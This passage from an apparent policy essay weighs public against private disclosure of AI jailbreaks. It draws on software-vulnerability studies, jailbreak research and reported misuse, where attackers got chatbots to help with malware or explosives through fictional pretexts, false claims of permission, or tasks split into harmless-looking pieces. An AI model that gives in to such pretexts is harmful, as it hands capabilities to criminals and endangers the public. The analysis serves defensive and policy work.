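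Publication raised the daily chance of a patch to nearly two and a half times what it would otherwise have been. In an earlier conference version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (2006), the same researchers put the increase at 137% and estimated that immediate publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. For illustration, suppose a company has a 2% chance each day of releasing a patch while the flaw is secret. A 137% increase makes that 4.74%, and the time by which half of such patches are out changes as follows:

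- if the flaw is secret: ln 0.5 / ln (1 − 0.02) ≈ 34 days
- if the flaw is public: ln 0.5 / ln (1 − 0.0474) ≈ 14 days

The main weakness is that the people who found the flaws chose whether to publish them, and their choices may have depended on how serious a flaw was or how easy it looked to fix. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the programmer's blog Shape of Code, shows why this matters. It reanalyzed data from 2001 to 2003 that the researchers had shared, and found that public flaws in the raw data went unpatched for longer than private ones. The blogger suggested that people tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that companies patch those first.

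The blogger then adjusted for severity, year and type of company, and concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took about 35% longer on average, but seems to have read the result backwards. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means that the patch tends to arrive sooner, and the average effect of private disclosure was positive. The coefficients for severity and open-source software were also positive, and Arora and colleagues had linked both to faster patches. On this reading, the adjusted model agrees with the raw data and contradicts the published study. The blogger admits that the model fits the data poorly, so it doesn't refute the study, but it does show that the direction of the result can depend on how a researcher adjusts for the finders' choices.

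Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. They suggested that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with companies and gave them useful analysis. If so, a respected intermediary can also speed up repairs, without the finder having to publish early.

Project Zero's record is evidence more about the threat of publication than about publication itself. For over a decade, Google's researchers let the affected company decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Project Zero (2019), a policy page last updated in July 2025, counts 2,131 flaws under its 90-day deadline. Companies met the deadline, including any extension, for 95.5% of them, and Project Zero published the other 95 before users could get a patch. One company's responses became 40% faster over seven years, and another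 began releasing security updates twice as often.

Google (2015) reported that companies had taken 90 days or less to fix 85% of the 154 flaws they had fixed by February 2015. Project Zero introduced its 14-day grace period that month, and from then until July 2025 companies fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days, also about 85%. They fixed another 238 in the grace period, bringing the total to 96.9%. So the share that met the original deadline hardly changed, and the higher total comes mostly from allowing two more weeks.

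Average repair times fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021, according to Schoen (2022), a member of the team. From 2019 to 2021, Linux developers took 25 days on average, Microsoft 83 and Oracle 109 (based on only seven flaws). Schoen cautions that the samples are small and that changes in what the team studied could affect the averages as much as changes in the companies' behavior. Companies also improved their security work for other reasons in those years, and there is no comparison group without deadlines.

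Even so, a before-and-after difference this large suggests that deadlines helped, and that the threat of publication was usually enough. Schoen suspects that the threat makes companies act faster on Project Zero's reports than on other people's. Project Zero says some companies have put its reports ahead of those with no deadline. Some of its success may therefore have meant longer waits for other finders, including amateurs.

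Few people who report jailbreaks have comparable leverage. Anthropic's bounty terms leave little room for a deadline. When xAI didn't reply to Barton-Cooper's report of a universal jailbreak, there was no accepted deadline after which publishing would have been normal.

### How long did public jailbreaks keep working?

OpenAI took down Pliny's GODMODE GPT within hours, but in 2023 it needed months to make ChatGPT resist public jailbreaks. Many people had posted those jailbreaks without telling the company first.

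Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, or in open datasets. The collection included 1,405 jailbreaks from 803 user accounts. Most accounts shared only one, but 28 kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days. The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by similar wording into 131 families of related prompts, which they called "communities".

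They then tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families on six language models. The questions covered 13 subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted, from malware to financial advice. To see whether the prompts lost their effect, they repeated the test on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT, and added 129 prompts from smaller families. The table shows the share of forbidden questions that each version answered.

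| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Smaller families, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

(The first column is high because the model freely answered many questions about law, politics and money.)

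The public prompts remained almost as effective in June as they had been in March. One of the most effective had been online for more than 240 days by the end of the study. This gives little support to the idea that publicity forces a quick repair, since anyone at OpenAI could have read these prompts on Reddit. But OpenAI had clearly acted by November. Most of the prompts from large families then worked less than 10% of the time, although three from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time.

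OpenAI did not explain the change. Shen and colleagues found that the November version refused even to add 1 and 1 if the question came inside one of these jailbreaks. It had apparently learned to recognize the jailbreak prompts and not just the harmful requests. That made the defense fragile. When the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the best success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%.

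So OpenAI probably did train its safeguard on wording that was public. But it may have found that wording in its own records, since people pasted prompts from Reddit into ChatGPT. Shen and colleagues had also reported their findings to OpenAI, and their paper first appeared online in August, between the June and November versions. The timing therefore fits several explanations, only some of which depend on publication.

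In a better test, researchers would privately report a set of fairly harmless jailbreaks to developers, then publish a random half and retest the whole set every week. If developers fixed the published half sooner, publication would be the likely reason. Nobody seems to have run such a study on jailbreaks.

The same paper makes a stronger case for warning other developers. The prompts were written mainly for ChatGPT, yet the best of them worked on 91% to 97% of questions put to four models from other organizations. A private email to OpenAI would not have protected those models. Shen and colleagues wrote to several of the developers and to FlowGPT, a site where many of the prompts appeared. Only LMSYS, the group behind the Vicuna model, had acknowledged the report by the time they submitted the paper. Publication reaches developers who don't answer private reports, but it only helps if they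 want to act. Databricks' model Dolly had a bigger problem than any particular prompt, since it answered 86% of the forbidden questions with no jailbreak at all.

### What can a developer learn from a few examples?

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) found in *Rapid Response* that a developer may need only one example of a jailbreak to defend against many similar ones. They tested six known types of attack, starting with a single successful prompt of each type. A language model then wrote 1,000 variations on each prompt, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers used these variations and harmless queries to train a filter that checks each request before the main model answers.

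Averaged over three language models, the filter cut the success rate of the same types of attack by 99.6%, and that of modified versions it had not been trained on by 93.6%. Across both sets, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the researchers trained the filter only on the original prompts, compared with about 1.3% when they added the variations. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

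A simpler defense, which searched for telltale text patterns, also stopped most familiar attacks but did much worse against modified ones. This resembles the weakness that Shen and colleagues found in the November version of GPT-3.5, and it suggests that good examples of attacks can be of little use when the defense built from them is poor.

For this method, the finder has to give the developer at least one full prompt, not just a redacted screenshot, but can send it by email. To find new attacks quickly, Peng and colleagues recommend responsible disclosure, bug bounties and monitoring, and a company can use all three without publishing the attack. Their results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument, made against Google's reason for not accepting jailbreak reports, that some repairs can be fast.

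The experiment is more favorable to developers than real life because it assumes that a company can recognize a harmful answer afterwards, even if it missed the request. The researchers also warn that attackers who know how the defense works may design around it, and that a quick repair is too late if one answer is enough to cause serious harm. Some of them worked at Anthropic, which would benefit if quick repairs were an acceptable substitute for models that resist every attack. Still, the experiment was possible partly because the test attacks were already public.

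Large companies can also find examples of attacks in their users' conversations. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by researchers at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere, used two public collections of real conversations with chatbots. The users had not been asked to attack anything. The researchers selected about 16,850 prompts that had gotten harmful answers from a lightly protected model, defined 35 tactics by hand, and had GPT-4 look for those and others. GPT-4 found about 105,000 uses of some 5,700 distinct tactics.

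The researchers applied the same analysis to 666 jailbreak templates from an earlier collection and found only 510 distinct tactics. The templates contained slightly more tactics on average than the users' prompts (6.6 against 6.3), but there were far fewer templates. A company with millions of users therefore probably has more varied jailbreaks in its own records than amateurs could post. An outsider can add a clear account of which attack matters and why, or an attack that nobody else has tried.

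Small developers and universities have few users whose conversations they can study. According to *WildTeaming at Scale*, leading developers keep their safety training data private, even when they let people download their models. The researchers therefore turned attack tactics into an open set of 262,000 training examples. It includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so a model doesn't learn to refuse everything that sounds suspicious. Models trained on more of these examples resisted attacks better without losing general ability.

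In this case publication made the improvement possible, since a private report to OpenAI would not have helped a university train its own model. But the publication was a large, organized dataset that included safe answers, which is quite different from a jailbreak prompt posted on X.

Amateurs' posts have become research material. The site Jailbreak Chat stopped adding prompts after May 2023, but Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compared newer attacks against ten of its most popular templates. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) drew on archived copies of the site for a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries, all from February to December 2023. The dataset is meant to test detectors that keep retraining themselves as attacks change, without waiting for people to label new examples.

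This use requires the exact wording of each prompt and, for *JailbreaksOverTime*, the date when it was available. But a researcher could release the prompts a year after discovering them, when most had stopped working, and still provide nearly everything these studies needed. It is also hard to trace any improvement in a commercial model back to these studies.

### Are recent models harder to jailbreak?

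Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 0DIN, a company that runs a bug bounty for flaws in AI systems, tests each new model against its whole catalog of known jailbreaks. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, a drop of 30% followed by a drop of 88%.

The last number is a minimum, because Anthropic shut Fable 5 down three days after its release, which cut the test short. Hall doesn't give the size of the catalog or define a jailbreak that "worked", so readers can't calculate success rates. If 0DIN added jailbreaks between tests, the models improved more than the counts suggest. 0DIN sells a tool for scanning models, so it benefits from the message that models are improving but still need testing. Hall blames the shutdown on Pliny's public jailbreak, although the evidence points much more strongly to Amazon's private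 report.

Even if the trend is real, the counts don't show what caused it. Hall describes the catalog both as the community's published techniques and as 0DIN's own collection, and doesn't say which of the jailbreaks Anthropic had already seen. Fable 5 also had stronger safeguards than any earlier Anthropic model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them, because it expected criminals to want the underlying model's hacking abilities. These efforts could explain much of the fall from 91 to 11, even if public demonstrations played no part.

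Anthropic repaired Fable 5 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and had it ready less than three weeks after the shutdown. In 2023, OpenAI took months to deal with prompts that anyone could read. The two cases differ in many ways, but Anthropic's case shows that a private report can lead to a fast and thorough repair without the details ever becoming public.

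The speed was due partly to the report and partly to export controls, which prevented Anthropic from selling its best model until officials were satisfied. Publication alone puts much less pressure on a company, but it is often the only pressure an independent researcher can apply.

The 99% is Anthropic's own figure, and it covers only the technique that Amazon reported. If the experimental results of Peng and colleagues apply here, the classifier will be less effective against modified versions of the technique. If Anthropic is right that the technique gave attackers nothing new, the pressure led to a fast repair that did little for safety and made the model less useful. A viral post could have the same effect, because the jailbreaks that attract the most attention are not necessarily the most dangerous.

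The public dispute may have done more good than the repair. On June 30, Anthropic announced its open program for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 and said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It also promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was in the most severe class. Anthropic made these changes after a public argument about how serious the jailbreak was, even though Amazon's prompts had stayed private.

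## Do public demonstrations help attackers?

Anthropic built its new classifier while Amazon's prompts stayed private. When a researcher posts an attack instead, criminals can read it as easily as the developer can. Some of them will use it, but the harm from publishing is only the misuse that would not have happened otherwise. Without the post, they might have found the same attack themselves, bought another one or switched to a model that refuses nothing.

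Suppose 100 people use a posted jailbreak to write scam emails. If 60 would have used another jailbreak and 30 would have used a model without safeguards, the post is responsible for only 10 cases. Nobody can observe what people would have done without the post, so researchers must estimate it by comparing flaws that became public at different times or in different ways. They have done this repeatedly for ordinary software, but hardly at all for AI.

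### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) used records that Symantec's security products had collected from 11 million computers. They started with publicly known flaws in Windows software, listed the malicious files that exploited them, and searched old download records for those files. If a file appeared before the flaw it exploited was public, attackers had been using the flaw in secret. The researchers found 18 such flaws from 2008 to 2011, and the secret attacks lasted 312 days on average.

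After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. But the researchers counted downloads of the malicious files before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards, so the two counts measure different things. The sample also contains only flaws that attackers were already exploiting. An attacker with a secret exploit has good reason to use it sparingly, and disclosure removes that reason. Before disclosure, attackers had used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 computers each.

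The study also counts any publication as disclosure, including a company's own notice with a patch attached. The study is good evidence that attackers read public announcements, but it doesn't show whether leaving out the details would have stopped them. For the victims of the secret attacks, disclosure ended about ten months in which their antivirus software could not recognize the threat.

### Full against limited disclosure

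Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, made a more useful comparison between attacks on flaws that the finders had published immediately and attacks on flaws that the finders had first reported privately. They used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their article for LSE Business Review. Bhattacharya's summary of the paper dates the alerts to 2006 and 2007.

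Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and reach more firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. The researchers infer that full disclosure also led firms to protect themselves sooner, so attackers gave up and moved on to other flaws. An earlier analysis, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), found slightly fewer attacks overall after immediate disclosure.

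That is plausible, but the alerts record attempted attacks, not successful ones, and the same number of attempts can do more damage if they come earlier. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on a flaw. If 60% of the targets still lack a fix, up to 600 attempts can succeed. If the attempts come later, when only 30% lack a fix, at most 300 can. Full disclosure would have to speed up protection considerably to offset that difference.

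The finders also chose how to disclose each flaw. Mitra and Ransbotham accounted for the flaws' recorded characteristics, but finders may have had reasons that no database contains. They also found that full disclosure helped attackers more when many flaws became public at once, presumably because security staff were already overloaded. This result seems especially relevant now that AI is producing so many reports.

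### Does public exploit code make attacks more likely?

Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021) compares flaws that have public exploit code with flaws that don't. Kenna sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, and it commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to do the analysis. The study covers almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020 and uses scans from nearly 500 organizations. Public exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, attackers had exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. From these figures we can work out how often attackers used each kind:

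- flaws with public code: 1.3 / 6.5 = 20%
- flaws without it: (3.7 − 1.3) / (100 − 6.5) ≈ 2.6%

Attackers were almost eight times as likely to exploit a flaw if exploit code for it was public. Among exploited flaws, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without it. But researchers tend to write exploits for serious flaws in popular products, which attackers would prefer anyway, and sometimes write them because attacks have already begun. Attackers also often manage without public code. About two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code, although some attacks need none, according to Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start*.

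The study's best-known finding is that attacks came 98 days earlier on average when the exploit code appeared before the patch. Kenna's chief technology officer said this research "should remove any doubt" that the practice is harmful. However, the study counts days from when the patch was released. If attackers start exploiting two flaws on March 1, and one was patched on January 1 but the other isn't patched until April 1, the study would count the second attack as 90 days earlier, although both began on the same day. Some of the 98 days may therefore reflect slower patches rather than faster attackers.

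Kenna Security also tested whether early exploit code helps defenders. Organizations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch, compared with 53 days for other flaws. The rules that let security products detect an attack also arrived later. This is evidence against the idea that a public exploit scares people into protecting themselves, but the ten-day difference may simply reflect that nobody can install a patch before the developer finishes it. The study doesn't settle whether publication makes developers finish patches sooner, as Arora and colleagues found.

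Together, the software studies give fairly good evidence that publishing full details before a fix is available makes attacks happen sooner. They are much less clear on whether it increases total damage.

### How long do defenders have?

Public exploits appeared quickly even before AI could write them. In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) studied 75,807 flaws and found public exploits for 3,164. Half of those exploits appeared within two days, but some took much longer, which raised the mean to 91 days.

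In a post on a security company's blog, *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock*, Gerlach (2026) reports that the average time between a flaw's publication and the first confirmed attack was 2.3 years for 2018 and minus 23 hours for 2026. The negative average means that attacks often came before publication, which can't have caused them. The comparison also exaggerates the trend. By August 2026, flaws published that year had been public for at most about eight months, while those from 2018 had had years for a late first attack to appear. This would lower the 2026 average even if attackers behaved the same way in both years.

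Even when the first attack on a flaw comes quickly, most attacks may also come later. In *The CVE Wayback Machine*, Pauley, Barford and McDaniel (2023) used servers on Amazon's cloud that only recorded incoming traffic, and observed attacks on 63 newly published flaws from March 2021 to March 2023. Some attacks came very soon after the flaw was announced, but the researchers estimated that existing filtering rules would have stopped 95% of the attack traffic if companies had installed them automatically.

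AI makes published exploits less necessary for skilled attackers, because a model can work from the patch or even from a hint, as happened with PHP2Shell. But it also lets unskilled attackers do more with them. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, found an example in files that attackers had left on computers in 2026. A French-speaking operator had used an AI assistant to turn public exploit code for React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, into an automated system for stealing passwords and access keys. One target list contained 9,180 addresses, and the recovered files held data from 54 targets.

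Talos rated the operator as a novice-to-intermediate programmer and saw no sign of original vulnerability research. Without the public code, the operator would probably have had to wait for someone else's tool. This is one of the clearest cases of a publication helping an attacker, but the publication was an exploit for ordinary software, not a jailbreak.

### Would somebody else have found it?

Publishing a flaw does less harm if attackers would soon have found it themselves. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens and got very different answers. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, was based on rare access to a private collection of exploits for flaws unknown to the software's developers. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used public records of flaws reported in web browsers, Google's Android system and other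 products.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr, Schneier and Morris |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 207 exploits, 2002–2016 | More than 4,300 reported flaws |
| First finder | A professional who kept the flaw secret | Anyone who reported it |
| What counts as rediscovery | Somebody else finds the flaw and it becomes public | A second person reports the same flaw |
| Rediscovered within a year | About 5.7% | 15% to 20% |

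The studies differ mainly in which flaws they include and which repeat discoveries they can detect. Professionals who want an exploit to last look for flaws that others will miss. Ablon and Bogart also couldn't count anyone who found the same flaw and kept quiet, so their figure is closer to a minimum. In the public records, many people searched the same products, often for a bounty, and tended to find the same accessible flaws.

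The estimated chance of rediscovery during an embargo depends on which annual rate is used. Rediscoveries were not spread evenly over the year. If they had been, the chance of one in a 90-day embargo would be 1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365) ≈ 1.4% at the RAND rate and about 4% to 5% at the higher rates, but Herr, Schneier and Morris found that about 20% of Android flaws had a second finder within 90 days. Both studies came before AI could search code, and three teams using it reported the same PHP flaw within two weeks. The old rates are therefore probably too low for any flaw that a current model can find.

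Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for jailbreaks. The best indirect evidence is in the article by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, which cites research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models just by combining simple techniques that were already public. If a model has that many working jailbreaks, an attacker who misses one can find another, even if no two people ever find the same one.

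Posting one more combination of familiar techniques is less harmful because attackers can already combine them themselves, though earlier publications supplied those techniques. Publishing a new technique is riskier than publishing a new prompt, since other people can combine the technique with everything they already have.

Companies that run bounties could provide better evidence by publishing how many jailbreak reports duplicate earlier ones. They would need to separate independent discoveries from copies, which is difficult when the finders use the same forums. For example, a day after Fable 5's release, a Russian-speaking forum user called d4rm3an claimed to have extracted its system prompt and bypassed its restrictions, according to ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026). Pliny made similar claims that week. They may have worked separately, or one may have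 learned from the other.

### What have attackers used against AI models?

In the clearest known case of attackers copying public jailbreaks, the jailbreaks failed. *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a January 2025 report by Google's threat intelligence team, describes people who pasted public jailbreak prompts into Google's Gemini chatbot, changing the final instruction to ask for malicious code. Gemini refused. However, Google could count only the attempts it noticed, and a successful jailbreak is harder to notice than one that ends in a refusal.

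Attackers have since had more success with ordinary lies. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations, a few of which succeeded. The group split the work into harmless-looking tasks and said it was doing defensive testing for a security company, a cover story that spies could easily think of without reading a published jailbreak.

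Cisco Talos similarly found no sophisticated jailbreaks in the files it studied. Most attackers got help by claiming that they owned the target, had permission to test it or were taking part in a bug bounty or hacking contest. The models sometimes objected, but often too late. One operator, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android televisions, had already received the basic attack software when the model objected. Public jailbreaks use similar excuses, so some attackers may have learned them there, but Talos doesn't trace any of the excuses to a published demonstration.

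This evidence has gaps. Talos saw only files that careless people had left behind, and more careful attackers may use better methods. Companies also choose which cases to report. Anthropic (2025) says it publishes threat reports to help others strengthen their defenses, but a company has little reason to disclose that a prompt publicly available on Reddit defeated its safeguards.

A report of misuse doesn't necessarily show that the attackers gained much. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that attackers were mostly adding its models to familiar methods to work faster, and were not gaining new abilities. Talos describes a wider range, from novices who produced limited tools they couldn't maintain to experts who used AI to build systems that ran whole attacks without supervision.

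### Trim's hacking tool

In March 2026, somebody calling himself Trim posted a tutorial on a Russian-language crime forum. It described six techniques for getting Anthropic's Claude Opus to help write malicious software. In June he returned with AI Pentest Checker, an automated tool for finding weaknesses in websites. It combined 14 conventional scanning tools with two AI models, using Claude Opus 4.8 to pursue the most serious flaws and the Chinese model GLM-5 to write reports. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and looked for partners to help him make money from it.

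This account comes from Maor (2026), *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, written for the security company Cato Networks. It relies on Trim's own posts, which were partly advertising. For example, Trim claimed that one of his techniques worked 90% of the time and that his income depended on these methods. Maor doesn't say whether Trim invented the methods or learned them from someone else's public demonstration, and doesn't identify any victims of the finished tool.

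One component probably did come from a public source. Trim said he had adapted a leaked Fable 5 system prompt to instruct Opus 4.8. He could have taken it from Pliny's posts or d4rm3an's, but Anthropic publishes its system prompts anyway. Maor seems to exaggerate the leak's significance, calling it "enormous" because it lets attackers see the exact wording of the rules. Fable 5's main protection against hacking requests is a set of separate classifiers, and Trim's tool ran on a different model.

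Trim's case is better evidence about whether attackers need jailbreaks. For requests that Claude refused, his tutorial recommended several other models, including a version of GLM-5 with its restrictions removed, which readers could run on a rented server. He still gave the hardest part of the work to Claude. Either Claude was noticeably better at it, or Claude's name helped to sell the tool. If Claude was better, a jailbreak of a leading model gives criminals better help than an unrestricted model does.

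### Boko Haram

Former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist movement in northeast Nigeria, say visiting instructors taught it to jailbreak chatbots. Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge spoke to 27 of them in 57 face-to-face interviews for a study published in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that, by their account, both main factions had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots to work on explosives, repair weapons and plan attacks. Members of one faction described repeated training sessions between 2023 and 2025, run by foreign operatives linked to Islamic State, who brought laptops and taught commanders how to write prompts and get around refusals. One session had some 30 to 50 participants.

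The methods were simple. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that one commander said users could claim to need the information for something like a movie, and that if one chatbot refused, they tried another. Fictional pretexts like this were among the first jailbreaks people posted after ChatGPT came out, so the trainers may well have learned them online, but they may equally have thought of them on their own. Neither account of the study connects the training to a particular public demonstration.

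It is also unclear how much the chatbots helped. Former members described more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks by smaller units, but the study does not measure the improvement or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. It relies on people's memories of conversations with older models, mostly in 2024. It does show that a determined group can pass techniques along privately and keep trying until something works. Keeping jailbreaks off X would not have stopped these instructors, though it might have made their first lessons harder to prepare.

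### What makes a post more dangerous?

In these cases, attackers rarely seem to have needed a public jailbreak. A convincing excuse was often enough, and when it wasn't, some attackers changed models. One Spanish-speaking criminal in the Cisco Talos files spent a long time arguing with a model that refused to attack apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to an unrestricted one that did the work quickly. That attacker obtained a database of more than 1,300 users. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* describes how criminals also sell tools built on commercial and downloadable models.

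Public prompts also tend to stop working. ZeroFox found a forum user who said that Telegram sellers offered jailbreak prompts at low prices, even though people like Pliny give theirs away. Perhaps the free ones stop working too soon, or buyers don't know where to find them. The horsepox paper showed that a small team could carry out the synthesis, but it is already widely known that chatbots can be jailbroken, so knowing only that another jailbreak exists adds very little.

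Publication helps attackers more when they have no good substitute. The strongest hosted models can do things that downloadable ones can't yet, and a universal jailbreak for one of them may take experts hours or days to find. Posting it saves every reader that work. The risk is greater if the same prompt works on several companies' models, because each company has to fix its own, and some may not answer reports.

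For illustration, suppose a post leads to 20 extra cases of misuse a day on each model it affects:

- one model, repaired in 2 days: 20 × 1 × 2 = 40 cases
- four models, repaired in 30 days: 20 × 4 × 30 = 2,400 cases

A quick repair protects less when attacks are automated, because a published program that writes new jailbreaks can produce another after each one is blocked. AI assistants make it easier to build such programs from a written description, much as the React2Shell operator built a working system from other people's code.

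Counting cases also gives a scam email the same weight as help with a chemical weapon. The harm from most jailbreaks depends on how many people use them. On the most dangerous subjects, a post could do enormous harm by helping a single capable group, and fixing the model afterwards would not take back the information they had obtained. The absence of a known disaster is weak evidence that such posts are safe, as it was with the H5N1 papers.

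AI companies could measure much of this themselves. When someone posts a jailbreak, the developer can search its records for the same wording, count how many accounts use it each day and see what they ask for. It can also check whether those accounts were already getting similar help by other means. The developer could then tell whether the post had brought in new attackers or given existing ones another way to get the same help, though it could not tell who had switched from another company's model.

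## What should an independent researcher disclose, to whom and when?

A developer can use its own records to measure the effect of a published jailbreak, but the researcher who found it has to decide what to publish before that evidence exists. Several groups have proposed rules for this decision since 2025. They broadly agree that the developer should usually hear first and that the public should eventually hear something. They disagree about which flaws justify delaying publication, how long the delay should last and who should pass the report on to other companies.

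### One report for everybody

The March 2025 proposal by Shayne Longpre and 33 co-authors grew out of a workshop the year before. Participants had called for standardized flaw reports, disclosure programs for AI and better infrastructure for sharing findings, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. The proposal combined the standard report with rules of engagement, which set the limits of good-faith testing. Researchers would get safe harbor if they stayed within those limits and sent a report that lets engineers reproduce the flaw.

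Some of the same people then built the reporting system. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first audited 12 reporting systems from AI companies, security organizations and AI incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, nine had some route to publication, and eight coordinated with other organizations. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields. Only two systems collected information on whether the flaw was already public, although the people who handle reports said they needed this to set priorities.

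The team also consulted 49 experts from 32 organizations, and security researchers tried early versions of the form on real flaws they had found. The finders wanted a short form, but the companies wanted details that finders often leave out, such as the exact model version and whether the person reached it through a website, another company's product or an API. FLARE-AI therefore has up to 30 fields, six of them required, and shows only the relevant ones.

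The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it does involve such images, the form stops and directs the finder to the proper authorities. Otherwise it produces a standardized file, which the finder can download without giving a name. The finder can also choose which developers, security agencies and databases should get it.

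This could save a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a shared flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more. But the version of FLARE-AI they released on July 1, 2026 was a demo that delivered reports to only a few organizations.

FLARE-AI can already send reports to VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate repairs. According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC staff will review each report and contact the affected companies if necessary, and they can issue catalog numbers and public notes. CERT/CC handled David Kuszmar's jailbreaks in much the same way in 2025, before FLARE-AI existed, so a finder can also report to CERT/CC directly.

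Nobody has yet tested whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge some risks. A collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason the system doesn't store reports centrally. Each additional recipient could still leak the details, as PHP's security team learned when it shared a fix in confidence. Some researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues also expected a flood of reports with only slightly different prompts.

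### A clearinghouse and a deadline

FLARE-AI passes reports on but doesn't judge them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse that would do both. It would accept jailbreak reports all year, grade them by one published standard, and notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, the finder could publish with credit and collect a developer-funded bounty, and the clearinghouse would publish how often each company's models failed and how long repairs took.

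The clearinghouse would solve several problems, including the lack of response Barton-Cooper got from xAI, but it would also create some. It would verify the identity of everyone who submits a report, which could exclude pseudonymous jailbreakers such as Pliny, whereas FLARE-AI lets people stay anonymous. Developers would pay for the bounties and help write the grading standard, so the clearinghouse would need protection from its own funders. After the Fable 5 shutdown, some people who find jailbreaks may not want the government to hear about them on the first day.

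No such clearinghouse for jailbreaks exists yet. The US government has a program, Gold Eagle, for coordinating work on software vulnerabilities, but experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown. They thought it could help organizations decide what to patch first, which would do little to help someone report a jailbreak. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a bill introduced on June 18, would have the standards agency NIST develop a voluntary reporting program. The Office of Rep. Deborah Ross, the bill's lead sponsor, describes the program as a way for AI developers to disclose vulnerabilities in their own models, so amateurs would benefit only indirectly.

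Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has written rules for its own staff that are easier to copy. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 27, 2026) divides flaws into two groups. One group is security vulnerabilities, which are reproducible flaws that nearly everyone agrees are undesirable, that could soon give malicious people meaningful uplift, and that have a specific and feasible technical fix. Most belong to traditional computer security, but Transluce also includes the most severe safeguard failures, such as universal jailbreaks. It tells the developer about these vulnerabilities first and generally publishes within 60 days, unless the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw and both sides agree to wait longer.

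Behavioral flaws include most other problems with a model's answers, such as flattery, manipulation or hate speech. For these flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer at all. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the wait, and whether the public would be safer knowing. For example, people choosing a chatbot for a teenager may benefit from hearing immediately that it encourages self-harm, and this information wouldn't help a criminal.

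Transluce lists five exceptions:

- It may withhold details that would do more harm than good, especially if nobody can patch the system.
- It may keep some attack prompts private so that it can later test whether a repair works.
- It may give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or lack a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbor.
- It may be bound by an NDA it signed to get special access.
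- It may remove personal information.

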